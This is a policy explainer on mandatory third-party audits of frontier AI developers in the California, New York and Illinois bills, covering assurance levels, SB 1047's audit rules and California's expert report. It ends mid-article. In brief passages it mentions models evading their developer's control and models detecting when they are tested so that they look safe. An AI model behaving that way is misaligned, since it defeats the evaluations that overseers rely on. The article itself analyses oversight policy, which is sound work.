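# Mandatory third-party audits in US state frontier AI bills, and why SB 53 and the RAISE Act left them out

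## What is a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer?

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, an outside body checks whether a company that trains the most capable AI models meets stated criteria, then signs a report of its findings. The criteria usually come from a law, the company's own written safety plan, or both. Several US states have considered requiring such audits every year. California's legislature passed a bill with this requirement, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, lawmakers in California and New York dropped audit requirements from the bills that became SB 53 and the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

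On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, so no auditor has yet reported under it. Members of Congress have also proposed audit requirements, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by Tam, a lawyer.

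### The companies and risks that the laws cover

The state laws pick out frontier developers mainly by computing power. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on a broad data set and can be adapted to many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois copied both the computing and revenue thresholds.

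SB 1047 had no revenue test. It combined the same computing threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, so a well-funded start-up with no sales could have fallen under its full set of duties but would escape the heaviest parts of SB 53. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, on the ground that capability bears more directly on risk than computing power does. A legislature has reason to prefer a numerical threshold, which a company can check before it starts training. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated, so SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

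"Catastrophic risk" is also a term with figures attached. In SB 53 and the Illinois act it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
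- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes meant "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage.

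A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing these risks. SB 1047 called it a "safety and security protocol"; SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework". Companies wrote such plans before any state required them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published one by May 2025. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up the model), and the risks of using models inside the company. The company largely decides what to promise on each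 subject, which greatly affects what an audit can establish.

### Compliance audits, adequacy reviews and model evaluations

People who argue about "audits" of AI companies often mean different things by the word. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before each release, whether the new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if the score passes a set threshold.

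In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires. Here the auditor would list the year's releases, ask for the test report on each, compare the dates, confirm that the version tested was the version released, and find out who looked at the score before approving the release. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence by depth. Organization charts and public statements show how a company plans to govern itself, and internal reports show how it turns those plans into procedures. Staff interviews show whether people follow the procedures, and codebases and monitoring systems allow a technical check. They also suggest that an auditor might first turn the framework into a list of specific controls. "We test before each release" could become "a named manager confirms a completed test report before the model goes live", which an outsider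 can mark as done or not done.

An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to keep the risk acceptable. In the example, the reviewer would check whether the test covers textbook knowledge but misses the practical steps at which amateurs fail, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and whether the company set the threshold too high. Testing before release might also come too late if employees have already used the model for months.

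A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do. An evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, for example about dangerous pathogens, scores the answers and reports the results. Its findings apply to one model, in one configuration, at one time. They don't show whether the company tested its other models or whether anyone acted on the score.

The results can easily differ. A company that runs a weak test before every release would pass the compliance audit but fail the adequacy review. If a company with an excellent framework hurriedly skips the test once, on a model that turns out to be harmless, an evaluation would find nothing wrong, but a compliance auditor should find the violation. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one part of it. Their example from information security is a developer that defends its public service well but its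 model weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the evaluators saw working.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each new model to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither provision requires the developer to hire an auditor, and it could satisfy the second by truthfully reporting that no outsider was involved. The Illinois duty is a compliance audit, since the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Brundage and colleagues want a broader audit. They define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, including industry best practice.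 Because it compares a developer with best practice, such an audit is partly an adequacy review.

The word "audit" has no settled meaning. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for a check against an organization's own rules, and keep "audit" for legal obligations and more formal procedures. That distinction has narrowed since they wrote, because SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

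### First-, second- and third-party assessment

People inside or outside the company can do any of these checks. In a first-party assessment, the developer's own staff do the work. In a second-party assessment, a contractor whom the developer chooses and pays does it. (In manufacturing, "second-party" usually refers to a customer inspecting a supplier.) In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the developer and reaches its own conclusions using criteria that the developer does not control.

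The argument for using outsiders is that almost nobody knows whether a developer follows its safety framework except the staff who carry it out. Homewood and colleagues note that even the company's directors and senior managers may not know. The staff who do know have a conflict of interest, because their company is also trying to release products quickly. Outsiders may not have that conflict, but they often see too little. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that give outsiders deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. By that description, much of the "external testing" that companies report is closer to second-party than to third-party assessment.

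An assessor paid by the developer can still count as a third party. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and Illinois allows a developer to pay its auditor so long as the payment does not depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues would add public disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a motive to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

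Using an independent auditor also makes it harder to keep a developer's information secret. To judge a developer's security, an auditor must see information that would help an attacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties. They propose safeguards from other sensitive industries, including supervised reading rooms, logs of every file the auditor opens, and dividing the work so that each member of the audit team sees only part of the material.

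### Assurance levels

An assurance level is how much confidence an auditor's conclusion is meant to give. The concept is modeled on financial accounting. To give "limited" assurance on a company's accounts, an accountant reads them, questions the managers, looks for figures that seem out of line, and reports that nothing suggested a material error. To give "reasonable" assurance, the higher level, the accountant gathers evidence independently, for instance by asking the bank to confirm the cash balance and tracing a sample of sales back to invoices, and states an opinion that the accounts are fair, though this is still not a guarantee. A reader who does not know which level of assurance was given could mistake a light check for a thorough one.

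The same goes for the biological-weapons test. One auditor might read the company's test report and interview the person who wrote it. Another might rerun part of the test and compare the scores. Both could truthfully report finding no breach of the framework, but their reports would deserve very different amounts of trust.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible:

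- At level 1, the auditor spends weeks, or at most a few months, on a particular system, tests it through the interface that outside software uses, and takes the company's statements largely at face value.
- Level 2 takes months at least. The auditor gets partial access to the workings of several systems, reads internal records, interviews staff from different departments and reproduces a sample of the company's own tests.
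- Level 3 is a multi-year engagement with full access to the models and the authority to examine any area of concern.
- Level 4 is continuous verification by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections, and its purpose is to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

They recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 achievable by mid-year, given some investment. They expected the two higher levels to be achievable in 2027 at the earliest, though they said even that was uncertain.

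The choice between the two lower levels matters a great deal for a compliance audit, whose main purpose is to find gaps between a company's documentation and its actual practice. According to the paper that defines the levels, an auditor at level 1 cannot detect those gaps, and some other fields would not call work at this level an audit at all. The Illinois act names no assurance level. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, so much will depend on how auditors and regulators read those phrases.

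### The five bills

New York enacted the RAISE Act in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul announced on December 19, 2025, that she had signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that makes the changes a governor negotiated in return for signing, then replaced the text. LegiPlex (2026), a legislative tracker, dates the chapter amendment's enactment to March 27, 2026. The audit requirement was in the bill as introduced, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes its removal to an earlier amendment, made before the final negotiations.

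California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, provides for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state designates to assess AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the arrangement as voluntary. A developer may do business in California without obtaining an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

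| Bill | Date and fate | Independent audit required? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024; vetoed | Yes, annually from January 1, 2026, had it become law |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 29, 2025; in effect since January 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, annually from January 1, 2028 |
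| SB 813 (California) | Signed September 9, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | No; developers may choose an assessment |

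## What would SB 1047 have required of auditors?

SB 1047 would have made every developer of a "covered model" hire an outside auditor once a year. The rules for the audit are in section 22603(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that both houses passed in late August.

A model would have been covered if its training passed the bill's computing and cost thresholds. A company that further trained an existing covered model would also have needed an auditor if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. As far as legislators knew, no covered models existed yet when they were writing the audit rules. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for coverage, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a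 hearing that June.

### The audit, step by step

From January 1, 2026, the developer would have had to hire a "third-party auditor" each year to perform an "independent audit". The bill defined neither phrase. The developer would have chosen the auditor, and nothing in the text barred a firm that owned its shares or sold it other services. The legislature left independence to regulations that the state's Government Operations Agency would write later. Apart from those regulations, the only standard for the work was "best practices for auditors".

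Under SB 1047, the auditor would have received unredacted materials "as necessary" to do the job. The bill did not mention staff interviews or access to the model. It required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, so an auditor with access to the model could have rerun a test and compared the results. But the bill set no assurance level, and an auditor might have met its terms by reading only the company's documents.

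The audit report needed four things:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance that the auditor identified, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

Auditors would have had to assess the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance. For example, an auditor would have needed to find out whether the head of safety could delay a launch or only recommend a delay.

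The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Attorney General. It could have made only the redactions reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but it would not have had to explain them. The Attorney General could have obtained the full report on request, and California's public records law would not have applied to the Attorney General's copy. The developer would also have had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years, so that anyone investigating a later accident could still read the auditor's findings.

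A bad audit report would have had no automatic consequence, and the developer could have kept selling the model unless the Attorney General sued and won. A developer that skipped the audit would have faced civil penalties only if the violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. Without such harm or threat, the Attorney General could still have sought a court order, damages and legal fees.

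SB 1047 would have banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the audit report. They would also have faced civil penalties for breaking the other audit rules intentionally or recklessly, but not through mere carelessness. The penalties appear to have been capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

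### What the auditor would have had to judge

SB 1047 would have required auditors to check a developer's "compliance with the requirements of this section", meaning all of section 22603. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. It also had to reevaluate its safeguards every year, send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The audit did not cover the bill's whistleblower protections or its rules for operators of large computing clusters,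 which were in other sections.

An auditor could have checked some of these duties by doing little more than comparing records, without judging how dangerous the model was. A developer would have had to implement its protocol "as written", and the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether staff had followed it. For example, a protocol might require two named managers to approve every transfer of model weights out of the training cluster. If the auditor compared the transfer log with the approvals and found that three of 40 transfers had only one manager's approval, the report would list three instances of noncompliance and might recommend software that blocks a transfer until both managers approve it.

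Compliance with other duties depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". Suppose the same developer's protocol requires a test for biological-weapons assistance before each release. Staff follow the protocol and run the test every time, but the testers get only two days and test only the version that refuses dangerous requests, even though customers can fine-tune the model in ways that weaken those refusals. The bill required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, including the risk from later modifications, so the auditor would have had to decide whether a two-day test was enough.

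The bill gave some guidance on that question. It listed four relevant considerations:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

If competitors spent weeks on the same test and included fine-tuned versions, the auditor would have had good grounds to find against this developer. But the auditor could normally have seen only the redacted public versions of competitors' protocols, and the bill made none of the four considerations conclusive.

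The "unreasonable risk" standard would have been even harder to audit. Suppose the developer improves its test and learns that the model helps untrained people complete a difficult laboratory step more often than a search engine does. It adds a filter that blocks most such requests, then releases the model. To decide whether the release was lawful, the auditor would have to estimate how often the filter fails and how likely someone who gets past it is to be able to build a weapon, then decide how much remaining risk of mass casualties is too much. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so two competent auditors with the same files could have reached opposite conclusions.

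The SB 1047 audit would have combined a compliance audit with an adequacy review, so a developer could not have passed simply by writing itself an easy protocol. But a private firm would have given its opinion on whether its own client had broken the law, in a report that the client had to publish and the Attorney General could read in full. An auditor who wanted to be hired again would have had a strong motive to avoid calling a risk unreasonable.

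The bill's wording might have made it easy for auditors to avoid judging whether a model should have been on sale. The report had to assess the developer's "steps to comply" and list any noncompliance that the auditor had "identified". A cautious auditor could have described the developer's testing at length and listed the missing approvals without making that judgment. The state's regulations could have ruled this out, but the agency had not written them.

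### Faults in the drafting

The agency's deadline for those regulations was January 1, 2027, a year after the audit requirement would have begun. The regulations also needed approval from the Board of Frontier Models, a new nine-member body that would have started only in January 2026 and five of whose members needed Senate confirmation. For the first year, auditors might have had only "best practices" to follow, in a field where people did not agree on what an audit was. However, the bill set no deadline for finishing a report, so a developer that hired its auditor late in 2026 might have received the report after the regulations took effect.

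Developers would have had to publish their first audit reports, and the Attorney General could have sued over them, so the bill did not treat 2026 as a trial year even though the rules would not have been ready. One can defend starting that early, because the first audits would have shown the agency what the rules needed to cover.

The bill also contained two wrong cross-references. Section 22603(e)(2) would have required auditors to follow the regulations issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code. But subdivision (d) dealt with updates to the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. The audit regulations were in subdivision (e). This mistake probably would not have mattered much, since subdivision (e) itself described the audit regulations as binding and specified which audits they applied to.

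The other mistake was in the penalties. The bill allowed a penalty for any violation of paragraph (e)(6) by an auditor, but for the other paragraphs of the audit rules it required proof that the auditor had acted intentionally or recklessly. Paragraph (e)(6) required the developer to publish the report and imposed no duties on auditors. The drafters presumably meant (e)(7), which banned misrepresentation. An auditor who lied would still have been liable, because a knowing misrepresentation is intentional.

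The same sentence contained another slip that could have caused more trouble. It applied the $50,000 limit to "a first violation of Section 22604", which covers computing clusters, not auditors. Read literally, the bill set no specific limit for an auditor's first violation, only the $100,000 limit for "any subsequent violation" and the $10 million total. A court would probably have applied the $50,000 limit to auditors as well, since the sentence makes little sense otherwise. Still, the bill did not clearly state an auditor's maximum penalty, which a firm would have wanted to know before entering this new business.

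### How the audit requirement changed during 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February 7 and September 3, 2024. At first, the bill did not require a third-party audit. The version considered at the June 18 hearing would have required developers to conduct audits, using third parties "as appropriate", and would have required a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, to set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors.

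The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making the audit mandatory. Starting January 1, 2028, its amendments would have required a developer to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. The committee's analysis gave no specific reason for the change, but it opened with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who argued that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

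The requirement had changed substantially by August 22. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that day's text beside the final one. The August 22 text already had the annual audit starting on January 1, 2026, and contained both wrong cross-references. The change must have come in the amendments of July 3, August 19 or August 22.

| Text | Start date | What the developer needed |
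|---|---|---|
| Before the June 18 hearing | None | Audits, with third parties "as appropriate" |
| Committee's June amendments | January 1, 2028 | A certificate from a state-accredited auditor before use or release |
| August 22 and final text | January 1, 2026 | An annual audit and a published report |

The final version moved the start date two years earlier but removed most of the power that the committee had proposed for auditors. In the June version, an auditor could have kept a model off the market by refusing a certificate. In the final version, the auditor would have written a report, and the developer could have released a model without a certificate. The final version also dropped state accreditation, so the state could not have rejected an unqualified auditor before the work began.

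The June version also fits poorly with the committee's assurance that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The state would not have approved models itself, but it would have accredited the firms whose approval every developer needed, which is fairly close to licensing. The final version gave the auditor no such approval power, so the criticism that the audit was a license applies to the June text, which legislators had abandoned.

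Even official accounts can blur this difference. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the next year's bill, summarizes SB 1047 as having developers carry out risk assessments "subject to third-party auditing, before releasing the models". That summary fits the committee's own June amendments to SB 1047 better than the version that reached Newsom.

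### What people said about the audit in 2024

The June analysis quotes several letters for and against the bill, and none of the quoted passages mentions audits. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, criticized the bill for vague requirements, harsh penalties, high compliance costs and liability for what other people do with a model. It also objected to the "full shutdown" requirement and an exemption that developers had to claim before training a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies.

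Supporters were just as general. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, wrote of "sensible guardrails" around serious risks. A coalition that included the nonprofit Future Society praised the bill's "clear standards" for developers of the largest models. No major frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, appears under its own name in the committee's list of supporters and opponents.

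Industry did not necessarily accept the audit. The Chamber of Commerce criticized an exemption that the committee's amendments deleted, so its letter must have addressed the earlier text, in which third-party audits were not mandatory. Its complaint about compliance costs could easily have extended to a yearly audit, but in the quoted letter it attributed those costs to regulatory uncertainty.

Reactions to the veto were also about the bill as a whole. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, said that SB 1047 would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

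### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His message to the state senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), does not mention audits or auditors. He objected mainly to the bill's coverage. It selected models by their cost and computing power, and he argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data. In his view, it imposed "stringent standards" on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation that was based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and that could keep pace with them.

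When Newsom warned in his veto message that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security", he was writing about a law that covers only the largest models, not about audits, though people do make the same criticism of weak audits. The "stringent standards" he mentioned may have included the audit, since it was one of the bill's requirements, but he did not say which standards he meant.

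Newsom also endorsed many of the bill's aims. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, with severe and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He did not say who should check whether developers follow those protocols. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models, which took up that question.

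## What did California's expert working group recommend?

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended that outsiders assess the risks of frontier models and check developers' safety claims. It did not recommend a mandatory annual audit.

### The group and its task

In September 2024, Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted a report that would help California support generative AI and develop guardrails against its material risks. According to a 2025 press release from the Office of the Governor of California, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, the group was to focus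 on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, the kind of evidence Newsom's veto message had asked for.

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced in December that it would take comments on a draft and then publish a final report for the governor and legislature. The draft came out on March 18, 2025, and the final report on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill and offered principles that legislators could draw on. Miles Brundage, who later led the *Frontier AI Auditing* paper, was one of the draft's reviewers.

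### Why publishing more information is not enough

The group wanted the state to require developers to publish more about their models. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. Their average scores were 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk, and 15 percent for the effects of their models once people use them.

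But a developer can publish only what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new, complex and quickly adopted. They gave three reasons to bring in outsiders. First, thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs or contracts. Second, they come from more varied places, backgrounds and disciplines, so they may notice problems that a company's staff would miss. For example, a team that tests mainly in English might miss that a model answers dangerous questions in another language. Third, outsiders can be independent, with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

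The group called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that legislators should use what developers know about their own models but make sure that someone else can check it. Much of the group's own evidence that risks had grown since the veto came from company documents, such as an April 2025 report in which OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

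Independent checks of such claims can produce different results. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, cited a test of OpenAI's o3-mini model on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organization, ran the test and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own. Without suggesting that OpenAI had been dishonest, the center argued that the science of testing AI is so young that even a good-faith test can be badly flawed, and that developers should publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat their tests.

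### The tobacco and energy cases

The group also looked at industries whose companies hid dangers they knew about. By the 1950s, independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52 percent higher death rate. That year, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while privately funding research that confirmed the harm. The first regulation of the industry, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies knew. A 1998 settlement with state and territory attorneys general required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

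The energy case is similar. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and warned of melting ice caps and higher seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but in public the company called such projections uncertain. In 1980, an engineer told an institute task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months later, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

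Bommasani and colleagues concluded that third-party risk assessment could have given policymakers better evidence and rewarded the more responsible energy companies. This is hard to test, and the history only partly supports it. In both industries, independent scientists had already published the right conclusions. More outside research might not have changed much, because well-funded companies were already casting doubt on existing research. The public lacked proof of what the companies themselves knew, and finding it meant reading their internal files. The two cases are therefore a better argument for auditors who can inspect company records than for researchers who test products from outside.

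The group cautioned that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Some commenters objected to the comparison, pointing out that AI companies already publish safety reports and frameworks and invite outsiders to attack their models. The group kept the cases in the final report. It acknowledged that many companies had published frameworks, but wrote that it was too early to know whether real accountability would follow.

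### The "race to the top"

The group predicted that requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, and having outsiders verify them, would change how developers compete. Anyone could see which companies were behind, and the resulting scrutiny would give those companies a reason to improve. Without verification, a careless company can describe its practices in the same terms as a careful one while spending less on them. The group also expected companies with verified practices to face less risk from lawsuits, because they could show they had followed best practice.

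This is plausible, but the group cited no study showing that it happens among AI developers, and the effect depends heavily on what the outsiders verify. A compliance audit would fault a company that once fell short of its own demanding standard but not one that always met a weak standard, so a developer that cared about its audit results would have a reason to promise less.

The group wanted industry-wide standards for transparency, which would reduce this problem. It suggested that companies' existing safety frameworks could become the basis for agreeing on which risks to track and how to measure them. It also suggested third-party auditing to keep the comparison fair. No such agreement existed when the group wrote its report.

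### Protecting outside researchers

The group's most specific proposal on third parties was legal protection for researchers. Most major models are already available to anyone, online or as downloadable weights, but companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw could lose access or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a legal "safe harbor" for independent evaluation. The group backed the idea and compared it to the protection for outside cybersecurity testers.

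It also called for rules on reporting what researchers find, including which systems to test and how much notice to give a developer before publishing. It recommended channels for warning other companies, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

A safe harbor protects people who test models they can already access. A protected researcher could show that a released model helps with a dangerous laboratory step, but could not find out whether the developer had tested for this before release or which managers had seen the results. The researcher also could not examine a model that the company uses only internally, although the working group warned about the risks of internal use.

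The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out part of this gap in its comments. It welcomed the draft's support for third-party assessment but wrote that the draft left out assessments done before a model's release. It asked the group to consider how the state could encourage developers to give qualified evaluators early access.

The final report calls for the public to know how much time and access outside evaluators had before release, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. It also suggests that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardized risk evaluations. Developers that do enough verifiable testing before release and publish a summary might be excused from some incident reporting. But the group did not propose requiring developers to give outside evaluators access before release.

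### Did the group ask for a mandatory annual audit?

The working group's final report mentions annual audits only once, when describing bills then pending in Illinois and New York. It says the bills share the goal of increasing transparency but does not endorse them or recommend that California copy their audit requirements.

Elsewhere, the group wrote favorably about auditing. It listed third-party auditing among the practices that its historical cases showed to be important. It suggested that developers could sometimes disclose information to a "certified, credible, third-party auditor" or a government agency instead of the public. It also named third-party assessment, alongside disclosure requirements, as a policy that a legislature might apply only to companies or models above some threshold, which suggests that it thought a state could reasonably require assessments. But it did not say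 how often assessments should happen, what standard assessors should use, what they should be allowed to see, or who should pay them.

This left legislators many ways to follow the group's recommendations. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual audits for SB 53 in July 2025, it presented them as carrying out those recommendations. Audits were one reasonable way to do so, but legislators could also have cited the group in support of a bill that instead made developers publish more and protected outside researchers.

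Opponents of an audit requirement could also cite the report. The group wanted obligations to be proportionate to risk, and warned against burdensome rules that give established companies an unfair advantage. It argued that California could increase transparency at "minimal, if any, cost" to other goals such as innovation, partly because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. That argument does not apply to audits, because an auditor has to do new work, possibly for months, and the developer's staff have to answer the auditor's questions. The group did not estimate what an audit would cost.

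In the final report, the group also responded to the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had noted that forcing companies to publish information can conflict with the First Amendment. The group wrote that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not highly subjective. It did not apply this standard to audit reports. If a court did, the standard would probably favor compliance audits over adequacy reviews, because a developer would find it harder to resist publishing a finding that it had skipped a promised test than an auditor's opinion that its model was unreasonably dangerous.

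### Does an auditor hired by the developer count as a third party?

Bommasani and colleagues contrasted third-party evaluators with "second-party contractors", and valued third parties because they lack "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. The Center for Democracy & Technology defined second parties as people with contractual relationships with developers. By that definition, the auditor in SB 1047 would have been a second party, since the developer would have chosen, hired and paid it.

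The group did not apply the distinction so strictly, since it called the requirements in the Illinois and New York bills "third-party audits." Still, its arguments for outsiders apply poorly to a hired auditor. One firm visiting once a year does not bring thousands of testers or a wide range of backgrounds, and it is less independent if it hopes to be hired again.

An auditor, by contrast, has access to the company's records and staff. Developers usually grant that access only under contract, so the people with the fewest ties to a developer will usually see the least.

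A state could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer a fee, or by certifying auditors and removing those who are too lenient with clients. The group mentioned certification only briefly. It wrote that policymakers need to get the incentives right for auditors as well as for AI companies, but did not explain how.

### The public comments

The group received more than 60 submissions on its draft, and academia, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter. The final report summarizes the comments without naming the commenters, so readers cannot tell whether a criticism came from an AI company or one of its critics.

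Commenters' criticisms of third-party evaluation, which some called auditing, were mostly practical. They wrote that the field of outside evaluators was immature and lacked standards and a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models they wanted to assess. Others doubted that California's government had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all.

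The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that the final report incorporated public feedback. The changes concerning outside evaluators were small. The group clarified that its proposed safe harbor would protect researchers and not AI companies, added the suggestion about using federal expertise, and put more emphasis on incentives for everyone involved in assessment. It said it had "different views" on many of the criticisms, but did not say whether those included criticisms about outside evaluators.

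The group largely agreed with its critics on standards. It called current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and cited new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could make a dangerous model look safe. It also left open which risk evaluations were reliable enough to base a law on. It still favored starting early, arguing that a state that waits for firm evidence may lose the chance to act, and that outside assessment is one way to produce that evidence.

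The group did not say where more evaluators would come from. It noted that thousands of people are willing to test models, but this is only a partial answer because finding a flaw in a chatbot takes different skills from auditing a company.

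## How did audits enter SB 53, and why were they removed?

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for about seven weeks in 2025. A California Assembly committee added it on July 16, with audits to start in 2030. Legislators had removed it by September 5, a week before the final votes. The committee later wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it did not say who had asked them to drop the audit requirement.

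### The bill before the audit

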